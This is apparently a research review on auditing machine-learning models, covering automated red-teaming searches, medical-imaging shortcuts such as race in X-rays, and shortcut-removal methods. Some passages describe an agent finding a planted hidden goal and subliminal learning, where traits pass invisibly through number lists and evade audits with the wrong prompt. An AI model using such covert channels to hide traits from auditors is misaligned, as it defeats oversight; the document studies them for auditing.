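| Search | Flagged | Verified | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| One optimised searcher, 180 seconds | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| Three simple searchers, same starting seed, 60 seconds each | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Three simple searchers, different strategies | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| One simple searcher, 180 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The optimised searcher found the most attacks, but they were all of one type. The counts are far too small to show which approach is best in general. Only 10 of the 49 flagged findings were real, so a search can raise many false alarms.

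Better measures of diversity exist, but each has a weakness. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how many of six threat categories a search reached, a count that can't include failures outside those categories. It also reports how far the findings were from known attacks, but new wording for an old failure may increase that distance. Grouping failures by cause would be more useful to an auditor, but requires knowing the causes.

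### Why searches settle on a few failures

A search guided by its past successes tends to repeat them. SURF weights each attribute by the total score of the saved prompts that contain it. Suppose it has saved five prompts with one attribute each. Three use formal language and score 80 each, one is in Russian and scores 90, and one is about cars and scores 70. The weights are then 240, 90 and 70, so SURF will choose formal language in 60% of its next draws, although the Russian prompt produced the worst failure. If formal prompts keep producing failures, they will soon fill most of the saved list.

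Murray and colleagues found that each run settled on a different region, so they typically ran 15 searches in parallel. Combining runs also helped a second agent that Anthropic built, which investigates one model in depth. It tended to stick too closely to its early hypotheses and uncovered a planted hidden goal in 13% of attempts. When Anthropic combined the findings of many copies, the success rate rose to 42%.

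Extra test runs reveal fewer new failures if they all start in the same way. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) counted the tasks on which an AI agent failed at least once in conversation with a simulated user. Restarting the conversation brought diminishing returns, while branching off partway through with a different user reply exposed failures on additional tasks.

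People have the same tendency when the reward encourages it. Players in *Beat the Machine*, for example, submitted harmless pages. Paying less for each repeat of a known failure might counteract this, but the auditors would need to decide which failures count as repeats.

### What the scorer counts as a failure

An automated search for toxic replies finds those that score highly, including harmless ones that the scorer has misjudged. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), a chatbot said that cats cannot be friends with humans, and the scorer gave this reply a 0.9871 probability of being toxic. None of the human participants got a reply that scored above 0.5. The researchers saw this as evidence of the strength of automated search, but part of its advantage may have come from the scorer's mistakes, since people trying to provoke real toxicity would have had little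 reason to ask about cats.

A correct scorer can also be too narrow. Murray and colleagues set SURF to look for five kinds of misplaced behaviour, including unnecessary code and unwarranted refusals. It could find triggers that nobody had listed, but it would have discarded any other kind of failure unless the response also showed one of those five behaviours. Similarly, technicians paid only for reporting false alarms have no reason to submit an X-ray on which the classifier missed pneumonia.

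Instructions to red-teamers limit what they search for before any attack is scored. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five models, changing only the attacker's instructions. Changing the area of harm named in the instructions typically altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Attacks succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm explicitly and 18.7% when they did not. However, the instructions came from only five templates, so other differences between the templates could explain this gap.

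Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision". Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured success rates rather than the number of distinct harms. Even so, auditors should publish the instructions with the findings and reserve part of the budget for failures that fit no category.

### From a failure to the feature behind it

A failing input has many features, and the failure alone doesn't show which ones matter. GPT-5.1 may have written code about the weather because the user repeated the word "if", because the request was vague, or for some other reason. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly observe such triggers in commercial models.

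The developers of the language model Tülu 3 released its training data, so the researchers could examine that data too. SURF had found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unwanted code when a prompt used formal vocabulary. A second program, TURF, retrieved the 1,000 descriptions of training responses that best matched this behaviour, then counted the properties of the corresponding prompts. Formal, elaborate vocabulary came up 831 times. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

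That is still only a correlation. To test a different suspected trigger, the researchers added LaTeX, a typesetting notation, to maths questions without changing their meaning. Tülu 3 then used a mathematical software package in its answers 50% more often, although it could not run the package, and its accuracy fell. This is the kind of edit used in counterfactual oversight, and it gave much stronger evidence than a collection of failed questions.

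The team also traced a failure by changing the training data. Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, apparently because about 250 training examples had taught it to reject false claims about inventions. Models trained with fewer of these examples, or with added examples of true claims, rejected true claims less often. A hospital that buys a classifier usually can't retrain it this way, so it would have to rely on edits.

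### Training on what the search finds

Developers often add red-team findings to the training data, hoping to make a model more reliable in general. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. One group of workers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages to fool the language model BERT, a second group wrote them to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and a third had no model to fool. All three groups received the same base pay, and the first two earned a 15-cent bonus for each question that the model got wrong.

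The researchers then trained several models on equal numbers of questions from each source. The table shows the average percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the reference answer, calculated from the published scores. Earlier researchers had collected the three adversarial test sets by asking people to fool a model.

| Training data (about 11,300 questions) | Three adversarial test sets | Twelve other test sets |
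|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Questions written to fool BERT, successful or not | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary questions | 24.3 | 43.9 |

Training on adversarial questions clearly improved performance on other adversarial questions but lowered it elsewhere, sometimes slightly and sometimes substantially. The questions that had fooled BERT were the worst training data for the twelve other sets. Adding them to 23,100 existing questions lowered RoBERTa's average on those sets from 46.6% to 42.2%, while adding ordinary questions raised it to 47.7%. Adversarial training data did help on one of the twelve, DROP, but its builders had also collected it adversarially.

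The bonus probably explains part of the harm, because it changed the kinds of questions workers asked. The ordinary questions in the validation set included 220 "who" questions and 148 "when" questions. An equally large set of questions that fooled BERT included only 159 "who" questions and 50 "when" questions. BERT was probably good at such questions, so workers who wanted the bonus had a reason to avoid them. A model trained only on the questions that fooled BERT then had fewer chances to learn to answer "who" and "when" questions.

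The models in that experiment are now old, and newer work has not settled the question for current ones. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that automatically retrains language models to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias. It reports improvements on tests aimed at those failures, but these results are weaker evidence about unrelated failures or new conditions. Developers who retrain on red-team findings should therefore test the model before and after retraining, using data that no red-teamer helped to collect.

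## Shortcuts in features people cannot see or name

A red-teamer can find an X-ray that a model misclassifies without knowing why the model failed, and sometimes nobody could tell by looking at the image. This can happen for three reasons, and different remedies fail for each.

Some signals are too faint for people to perceive, such as the trace of how one scanner compresses its images. Other patterns are visible but have no name, such as a slight difference in grain that a radiologist might notice between two sets of images. Still other properties have ordinary names, but a model can detect them in the input and people cannot. The best-known example is a patient's race in a chest X-ray.

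| Case | What fails | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Signal below perception | Experts' lists, edits by hand, looking at displays | Filtering or distorting the whole image |
| Visible pattern without a name | Lists, tags, keyword searches | Altered images that experts compare by eye |
| Nameable property people cannot read | Checking by eye whether an image or an edit shows it | Records of the property, which let auditors compare groups |

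Heat maps are unreliable even for visible patterns, since they mostly missed the blurred backgrounds in Adebayo and colleagues' tests.

### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks identified Black patients in three large collections of chest X-rays, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection they were trained on and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other collections. The AUC was 0.81 on mammograms.

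The team started from a widespread belief among radiologists that people cannot do this. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) later supported that belief, reporting that a chest X-ray model encoded far more information about race than board-certified radiologists could read.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an ordinary explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include bone, left the AUC at about 0.95. But after training on data in which disease was equally common in each group, the AUC was only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means leaving images out, so having less data might explain part of the drop.

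Degrading the images did not reliably hide race either. Networks trained on images that kept only fine detail still performed well, even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the pictures were X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 × 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 × 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. Noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blur to between 0.64 and 0.72.

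The researchers also failed to find where in the image the signal for race was. They divided X-rays into nine parts, and removing any one part made little difference. In most cases, a single part worked almost as well as the whole image. Covering the regions that heat maps highlighted lowered the AUC, but it stayed at or above 0.67. An auditor therefore can't remove the information about race by covering part of an X-ray.

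### Why decoding a feature does not prove reliance

Researchers trained these networks to predict race, so their success does not show whether a network trained to find disease uses race. A common test freezes the disease network and trains a new final layer to predict race from its internal activity. If the new layer can do this, race is *decodable* from the network.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain why this does not prove reliance. Suppose a network describes each image by two numbers, h₁ and h₂, which vary independently and by the same amount, and that

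disease score = h₁ + h₂

race signal = h₁ − h₂.

A new final layer can calculate the race signal, h₁ − h₂, exactly. But if h₁ rises by 1 and h₂ falls by 1, the race signal changes by 2 and the disease score stays the same. Suppose a second network has the same two numbers but a disease score of 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂. This equals (h₁ + h₂) + 0.5(h₁ − h₂), so the second network uses the race signal. The decoding test gives the same result for both networks.

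Glocker and colleagues ran the test on networks that had learned very different things. The table gives the AUC for recognising each group in one collection of chest X-rays.

| What the network had learned before the test | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs, no X-rays | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
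| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race was as decodable from the network trained on photographs as from the disease networks, even though the photograph network had never processed an X-ray and so could not have learned a medical shortcut. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* (2024) reports a similar result for three models of breast density. The AUC for race was 0.79 to 0.83, whether or not a model's training data had included patients of different races.

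To show that a model relies on a feature, auditors have to make a change and see whether the diagnosis changes. They can edit the feature in the input, alter the model's internal activity that corresponds to it, or retrain the model after changing only how strongly the feature correlates with the disease. Zech and colleagues used the third method when they varied how pneumonia cases were divided between two hospitals. Editing the input is much harder when the feature is race in an X-ray, because nobody knows where the signal is or can see whether the edit worked.

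The evidence on diagnostic models is therefore mostly indirect. Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict race and sex as well as disease, and its accuracy on disease hardly changed. If race had been a useful clue that the original network lacked, accuracy should have improved. The internal activity that best separated ill from healthy patients also showed no obvious pattern by race. The team found no strong evidence that the models used race, but warned that its methods could miss weak effects. After the researchers balanced the test data for race, age and disease rates, the model still detected fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) in 78% of White patients who had it and 72% of Black patients who had it.

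Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, conclude that medical models use demographic shortcuts. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays, varying the task, the demographic attribute and the training method. When an attribute was easier to decode from a model, the model's error rates tended to differ more between groups. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five combinations of task and attribute that they highlight. This is suggestive, but the training method could affect both how easily an attribute can be decoded and how much error rates differ, without one causing the other.

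Their attempts to remove shortcuts give somewhat stronger evidence that models rely on them. When ordinary models looked for an enlarged heart, the share of cases they missed differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Methods designed to remove shortcuts could close this gap with a similar overall AUC. But these methods may also change other features, and age is related to real disease. The evidence of reliance is still clearer for age than for race, since it remains unsettled how much diagnostic models use the information about race that they encode.

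### Predictive features too small to see

An expert could list race as a possible shortcut because it has a name. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that classifiers can also learn from patterns that people cannot see or name.

They were studying adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Many researchers had treated these as glitches. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the changes often alter features that really do predict the answer. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the strength of a feature in image x, scaled to have an average of zero. The feature is useful if

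average of y × f(x) > 0.

A feature survives tampering if the average stays above zero when an adversary makes the worst allowed small change to every image. The team calls a feature that is useful but doesn't survive "non-robust". This sense differs from robustness across hospitals, so "fragile" is clearer here.

The experiment went as follows.

1. The researchers trained an ordinary classifier on labelled photographs.
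2. For each training photograph, they picked a target class, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat.
3. They changed the pixels very slightly until the classifier answered "dog". To a person, the picture still showed a cat.
4. They labelled the changed picture "dog".
5. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version they picked the target at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that, for example, every cat became a "dog". The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

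| Training data | CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a classifier that learned from the visible features would consistently give wrong answers, such as calling ordinary cats "dogs". The new classifier still did far better than guessing, so it must have learned largely from the tiny changes, and what it learned also applied to untouched photographs.

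Critics found limits to this explanation. Goh showed that the random version leaks some information a person could in principle see, because a tiny change can make a cat very slightly more like a dog. He estimated that this leak accounts for only a little of the accuracy, and it cannot easily explain the result with the fixed rule. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled one model but did not transfer to others, and a new classifier could not learn the task from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular model. So some adversarial examples are probably glitches and others contain predictive features.

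A fragile feature is not necessarily spurious. The fragile features in the experiment helped models classify ordinary test photographs, and some might remain predictive at every hospital. But experts can't judge whether a feature will do so if they can't tell what it is. Comparing models may not reveal it either, since Ilyas and colleagues argue that different networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. They also warn that methods which make explanations look sensible to people may hide the features a model uses.

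### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Language models can also pick up traits from data in which people find nothing suspicious. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model through text unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

The researchers told the teacher to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators, so an expert who read the remaining lists would have found only numbers. They trained the student on 10,000 of these lists, without showing it the teacher's instructions, and asked about its favourite animal before and after this training, using the earlier answers as a baseline.

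The teacher and student usually have to come from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports training Qwen students on lists from OLMo, a different model family, and OLMo students on lists from Qwen. With OLMo teachers, Qwen students named cats, dogs and tigers no more often than before training. With Qwen teachers, the largest increase among OLMo students was for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2%, and they named tigers less often.

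A likely reason is that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns the same shift. The same direction would mean something else in an unrelated model. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related effect when a student learns from a judge's scores instead of text the judge wrote. The effect was inconsistent across traits, and the researchers did not detect it when the judge came from another base model.

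Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even within one model family. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Add-ons that were too small or too large transferred the trait weakly or not at all, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. For one size of add-on, the table shows how often students mentioned wolves, compared with a baseline of 8.9%.

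| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

Nief and colleagues call this an unstable way to pass on behaviour, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes it as brittle. But the student in the last row mentioned wolves almost every time with one prompt and almost never with another, so an audit that used the wrong prompt would have missed the trait. The LoRA explanation also covers only the downloadable models that the team could inspect. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not publish how it fine-tunes them.

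Besides decoding, the team switched off the add-on only where the model processed the word "Qwen" in its prompt, and the animal preference weakened or disappeared. Switching it on only there restored most of the preference. This is direct evidence that the behaviour depended on that part of the computation. Such evidence is still missing for race in diagnostic models.

### Remedies that do not need a name

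Auditors can filter or randomise a whole channel of the input, such as fine texture, orientation or colour, without knowing which feature in it is harmful. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) randomly rotated, slanted, shrank and bent chest X-rays before training. This needs no record of anyone's race. The AUC for recognising Black patients fell from 0.954 to 0.826, while the AUC for recognising sex fell only from 0.992 to 0.986. The average AUC for detecting disease fell from 0.744 to 0.724.

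Distortion weakened one signal but could not remove another, and it did not clearly make the diagnoses fairer. The difference in error rates between racial groups fell from 0.055 to 0.052, but the margins of error overlapped almost completely. The difference in AUC between age groups rose slightly.

Ilyas and colleagues tried to filter out fragile features by rebuilding each training photograph to keep mainly the features used by a classifier that resists tampering. A classifier trained normally on the rebuilt photographs also resisted small changes. However, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that under larger changes this approach gave only 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for *adversarial training*, which trains a model directly on tampered images.

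Even adversarial training may leave fragile features for a model to learn. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) describes repeating the relabelling experiment with images altered during adversarial training. The resulting classifiers were over 55% accurate on ordinary photographs. But they started from a model that had already learned the task, so some of that accuracy may have come from its earlier training.

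Filtering worked better for subliminal learning. As Nief and colleagues recount, Schrodi and colleagues identified the places in the number lists where the teacher and student would have predicted different digits, and the effect disappeared when they excluded those places from training. Developers could also use a teacher from a different base model, and neither remedy requires anyone to guess the trait.

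Researchers can also compare a model's results across sites and devices, which requires only a record of where each image came from. Yang and colleagues tested one model at two institutions. At the first, it wrongly called ill women and ill men healthy about equally often. At the second, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Such a comparison reveals harm but doesn't identify the feature that causes it.

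Similar results at two sites are harder to interpret. Glocker and colleagues trained a model on each of two datasets and found much the same differences between groups with both. They suspect the make-up of the test data explains this, but both models might also have learned the same shortcut. Restricting images to a single type of equipment or a single hospital doesn't remove every signal either, since Gichoya and colleagues could still predict race with models trained on such images.

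Auditors can also probe a model's internal activity. A probe that predicts a patient's hospital needs hospital labels, but nobody has to name the cue that identifies the hospital. The results vary with the probe. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) reports running 13 detection methods on chest X-ray models, using patients with matching diagnoses. On average, 6.3 of the 13 methods flagged race, but three methods flagged everything. Among the other ten, the average was 3.3.

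Probing is more useful for choosing between models. Yang and colleagues selected models using data from one source, then measured the differences between groups in 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. On the outside data, models chosen because the attribute was hardest to decode from them had smaller differences, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest differences on the original data. A hospital could use this result to choose between two accurate models, even without proof that either relies on the attribute.

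Amplification is meant to strengthen a signal until people can recognise it. Counterfactual images can do this for some features, as when dermatologists noticed the pink tint that changed a skin classifier's predictions. But Gichoya and colleagues' filtered X-rays suggest that amplification is of little use when people cannot interpret the signal it shows them. A network could still predict race from the detail the filter isolated, but radiologists could not interpret the pictures.

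For language models, software can sometimes translate the signal into words. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a student's hidden trait without the training data, by comparing the changes in the student's weights with directions that represent words in the base model. An expert who would have found nothing in the number lists could then judge the word "wolf". The method probably works best for traits that one word can describe.

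### What an expert label can still contribute

When experts cannot see a feature, they can still judge whether an intervention has preserved the evidence for the correct answer. A radiologist can look at a blurred or distorted X-ray and say whether the pneumonia is still visible. If it is, auditors need to explain any change in the model's diagnosis. If it is not, the filter has removed the signs of disease along with any shortcut, and auditors learn little about either from the test. They also need to check that the model isn't failing just because the image is unlike anything in its training data.

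Experts can also correct the labels. Glocker and colleagues point out that if doctors have systematically misdiagnosed one group, the records will contain the same error, and balancing the test data will not remove it. Someone has to re-examine those patients' images, which takes medical skill but does not require guessing which features the model uses.

Experts also have to decide how much properties like race, age and sex can legitimately influence a model. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where sex is a real cause and a model should take it into account to the right degree. A radiologist can make that judgement about a named property even without being able to see it in the image. Auditors have to rely on how the model performs when conditions change if a fragile feature has no name, because nobody can judge how much influence it should have.

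## Removing shortcuts nobody has named

When nobody can name the shortcut, researchers can still repair a model by filtering or distorting the input, or by using one of several training methods that rely on indirect signs of the shortcut, such as the examples a model gets wrong. Researchers usually judge these training methods by *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the group (a combination of class and spurious feature) where it does worst.

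### Reweighting a first model's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simple procedure.

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model, counting each listed example many times.

Models tend to learn easy shortcuts first, so their early mistakes include many examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In the task of telling landbirds from waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the listed mistakes. The list included 87.5% of all the waterbirds on land in the training set. Counting each listed image 50 times in the second training run raises the weight of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to about 14%, without any input identifying the background as the shortcut.

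The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent. Learning from Failure is a similar method that trains a deliberately biased model alongside the final one. Group DRO minimises the error on the worst group directly, which requires a group label for every training example.

| Method | Birds | Hair colour (sex) | Sentence pairs (negation words) | Toxic comments (identity groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
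| Ordinary training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

However, every method in the table relied on group labels. Liu and colleagues used labels on a separate validation set to choose settings, such as when to stop training the first model and how many times to count each mistake. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on birds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on hair colour. Both figures are lower than those for ordinary training, although the settings for ordinary training were chosen with group labels.

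The method needed few labels. On birds, 119 labelled images were enough, though half as many gave only 76.0%. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that somebody had to know the background mattered before anyone could write any labels.

Results also depend heavily on the other training settings. When Alavi (2026, *Peel, Don't Whack*) reran Just Train Twice with the same optimiser as every other method, it got 80.6% on birds but only 49.8% on hair colour. Alavi also tested ShortcutProbe, a newer method that needs no group labels. It raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 85.6% on birds and from 44.8% to 82.4% on hair colour, but did not improve it on either version of Spawrious, a harder test. So methods without group labels can work well on some data, but an auditor without such labels cannot directly tell whether they have worked.

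### Inferred environments and models that disagree

An *environment* is a set of data collected under the same conditions, such as the X-rays from one hospital. A feature that predicts the diagnosis equally well in every environment is more likely to be robust. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) tries to use this idea when nobody has recorded the environments.

1. Train an ordinary model, which will probably rely on a shortcut.
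2. Use its errors to split the training data into artificial environments, chosen so that the features it relies on predict the label well in one and badly in another.
3. Train a new model with a penalty for using features whose relation to the label differs between these environments.

In the pneumonia example, one environment would ideally contain the images where the marker gives the right answer, and the other would contain those where it gives the wrong answer. Training would then penalize the new model for using the marker.

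Reweighting and environment inference both need some training examples in which the shortcut fails. If the marker gives the right answer in every training image, training models that disagree may still work.

1. Collect unlabelled images from new conditions, such as a third hospital.
2. Train two models together. Both must fit the labelled training images, but they pay a penalty for giving the same answers on the new ones.
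3. Ask an expert to diagnose a few of the patients on whom the models disagree, and keep the model that is right more often.

One model may then learn to rely on the marker and the other on the state of the lungs. With two possible diagnoses, exactly one model is right about each disputed patient. If the better model is right about 90% of them, it will be right about most of a random sample of five 99% of the time. The expert only has to read X-rays, without naming any feature. But the method fails if each model learns a different shortcut, or if the marker still correlates with pneumonia at the third hospital.

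### Why the training data cannot settle the question

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no method can reliably separate robust from spurious features using only inputs and labels pooled from several environments. For any such data containing a spurious feature, there is another process that would produce exactly the same data but has different robust features. (They count the direct causes of the label as robust, and call them invariant.)

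The example has a label and two features, each of which is 0 or 1. Half the data come from each of two environments, here called hospitals. In process A, feature 1 is robust and matches the label 75% of the time in both hospitals. In process B, feature 2 is robust and matches the label 85% of the time in both hospitals.

| | Feature 1 matches the label | Feature 2 matches the label |
|---|---|---|
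| Process A, first hospital | 75% | 80% |
| Process A, second hospital | 75% | 90% |
| Process A, pooled | 75% | 85% |
| Process B, first hospital | 80% | 85% |
| Process B, second hospital | 70% | 85% |
| Process B, pooled | 75% | 85% |

The pooled rows are identical for the two processes, and so is the frequency of each combination of matches. Within each process, the two features match the label independently of each other, so both match in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of cases. Only feature 1 matches in 11.25%, only feature 2 in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm that sees only the pooled data must therefore produce the same model for both processes. If that model follows feature 2, it will fail under process A at a hospital where feature 2 usually doesn't match the label, and if it follows feature 1, it can fail in the same way under process B.

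Lin and colleagues confirmed this with two datasets of coloured handwritten digits. In one, the digit's shape was robust and its colour spurious, and in the other the roles were reversed. The spurious feature matched the label in only 10% of test images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Invariant risk minimisation applies the penalty from the third step of EIIL to the true environments.

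| Method | True environments supplied | Shape is robust | Colour is robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL would look successful to anyone who tested it only on the first dataset. It assumes that the feature an ordinary model prefers is the spurious one, and that assumption was false on the second dataset.

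The same caution applies to general changes in training. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that training on smaller batches reduced reliance on colour in a similar digit task. This helps when colour is the shortcut, but would presumably do harm if colour were the robust feature.

### Information that makes the problem solvable

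Knowing which hospital each image came from is enough to solve the example. Invariant risk minimisation measures how unstable a feature is by

penalty = loss of one shared classifier − loss of separate classifiers fitted to each hospital.

Under process A, a shared classifier that uses feature 2 gives its prediction a probability of 85%, while separate classifiers for the two hospitals would give 80% and 90%. Sharing one classifier therefore increases the usual logarithmic loss by about 0.01 per example. With feature 1, sharing adds no loss, because 75% is the correct probability at both hospitals.

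Often nobody has recorded the environments, but other information is available, such as the date or place of collection. ZIN's software uses only this information to split the data into environments that make the penalty as large as possible. Without this restriction, the software could put every image where feature 1 matches the label in one group and the rest in another. Feature 1 would then match 100% of the time in one group and never in the other, so it would look spurious even under process A.

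Lin and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for their method to find the robust features. In the example, the extra information must separate cases where the spurious feature behaves differently, without making the robust feature look unstable. A scanner's serial number might meet these conditions for X-rays, but a patient's record number probably would not.

Experts can help choose this information. A technician might suggest splitting the data by department, for example, without knowing what trace each department's scanners leave. A radiologist can also rule out some processes directly. If feature 2 is the hospital's marker, they don't need data from two hospitals to know that it doesn't cause pneumonia. The theorem therefore requires some knowledge or assumption that is absent from the pooled data, but nobody has to name the shortcut. The group labels used in Just Train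 Twice and the expert's diagnoses of disputed patients also supply such knowledge.

### When removing one shortcut exposes another

Real data usually contain several shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) reported that reducing a model's reliance on one can increase its reliance on another. One of the paper's tests, UrbanCars, uses photographs in which both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car. When Alavi ran the Just Train Twice method on UrbanCars, misleading backgrounds no longer lowered accuracy, but the loss from misleading objects grew to 16.4 points.

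Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Training on images with randomised backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with randomised backgrounds, to 85.8% with randomised watermarks, and to 98.2% with both.

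Alavi's explanation is that shortcuts can cancel each other out. Suppose the pneumonia classifier adds up three votes, with a weight of 2 for the lungs, 1.5 for the marker and 3 for the scanner type. The lung vote is always correct. For patients where only the scanner vote is wrong, the total is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the classifier is right. If developers remove the marker vote, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the classifier is wrong about these patients. It relies on the scanner as much as before, but the marker no longer offsets the scanner's error.

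The worst case still improves, because the total where both shortcuts mislead rises from −2.5 to −1. Removing the scanner's vote first would have been better, because the lungs would then outweigh the marker by 2 to 1.5 and the classifier would be right in every group, even with one shortcut still in place. A partial repair can therefore be enough if it removes the strongest shortcuts.

This problem differs from the one Joshi and He described, in which editors leave out robust features. Alavi's proofs, which AI tools helped draft, cover only a simplified linear model, but image classifiers mostly behaved as the proofs predicted. In a test with four planted shortcuts, 97.6% of the significant changes in group accuracy went in the expected direction. In a test with eight, removing four lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

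Other researchers consider the problem unsolved. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that tests for known shortcuts do not show whether a repaired model now uses meaningful features. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, but leaves unknown shortcuts and interactions between shortcuts for further study.

One response is to search for shortcuts again after each repair. Alavi's program uses language and vision models to compare images that are difficult for a classifier with images it classifies correctly and with high confidence. The program then suggests what differs and tests each suggestion by editing images. In one run on the birds, it found the watermark only after it had corrected for the background.

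With exact edits from a ready-made library, the program reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% on UrbanCars, compared with 20.0% for ordinary training. But the library contained only edits that suited these tests, so the program only had to choose an edit rather than invent one. When software generated the edits, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 72.0%, and the result on hair colour was slightly worse than with ordinary training. Only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the program's checks actually changed the background.

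### A length penalty that changed more than length

Language models present a further difficulty because training changes the answers that a reward model has to score. Reward models often prefer long answers, and a developer may subtract points for length to correct this. In their experiment, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with the reward

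reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100,

where tokens are words or parts of words and λ sets the size of the penalty. They trained four copies of the model at each of three settings.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Largest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
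| Correct answers to open questions | 56% | 41% |

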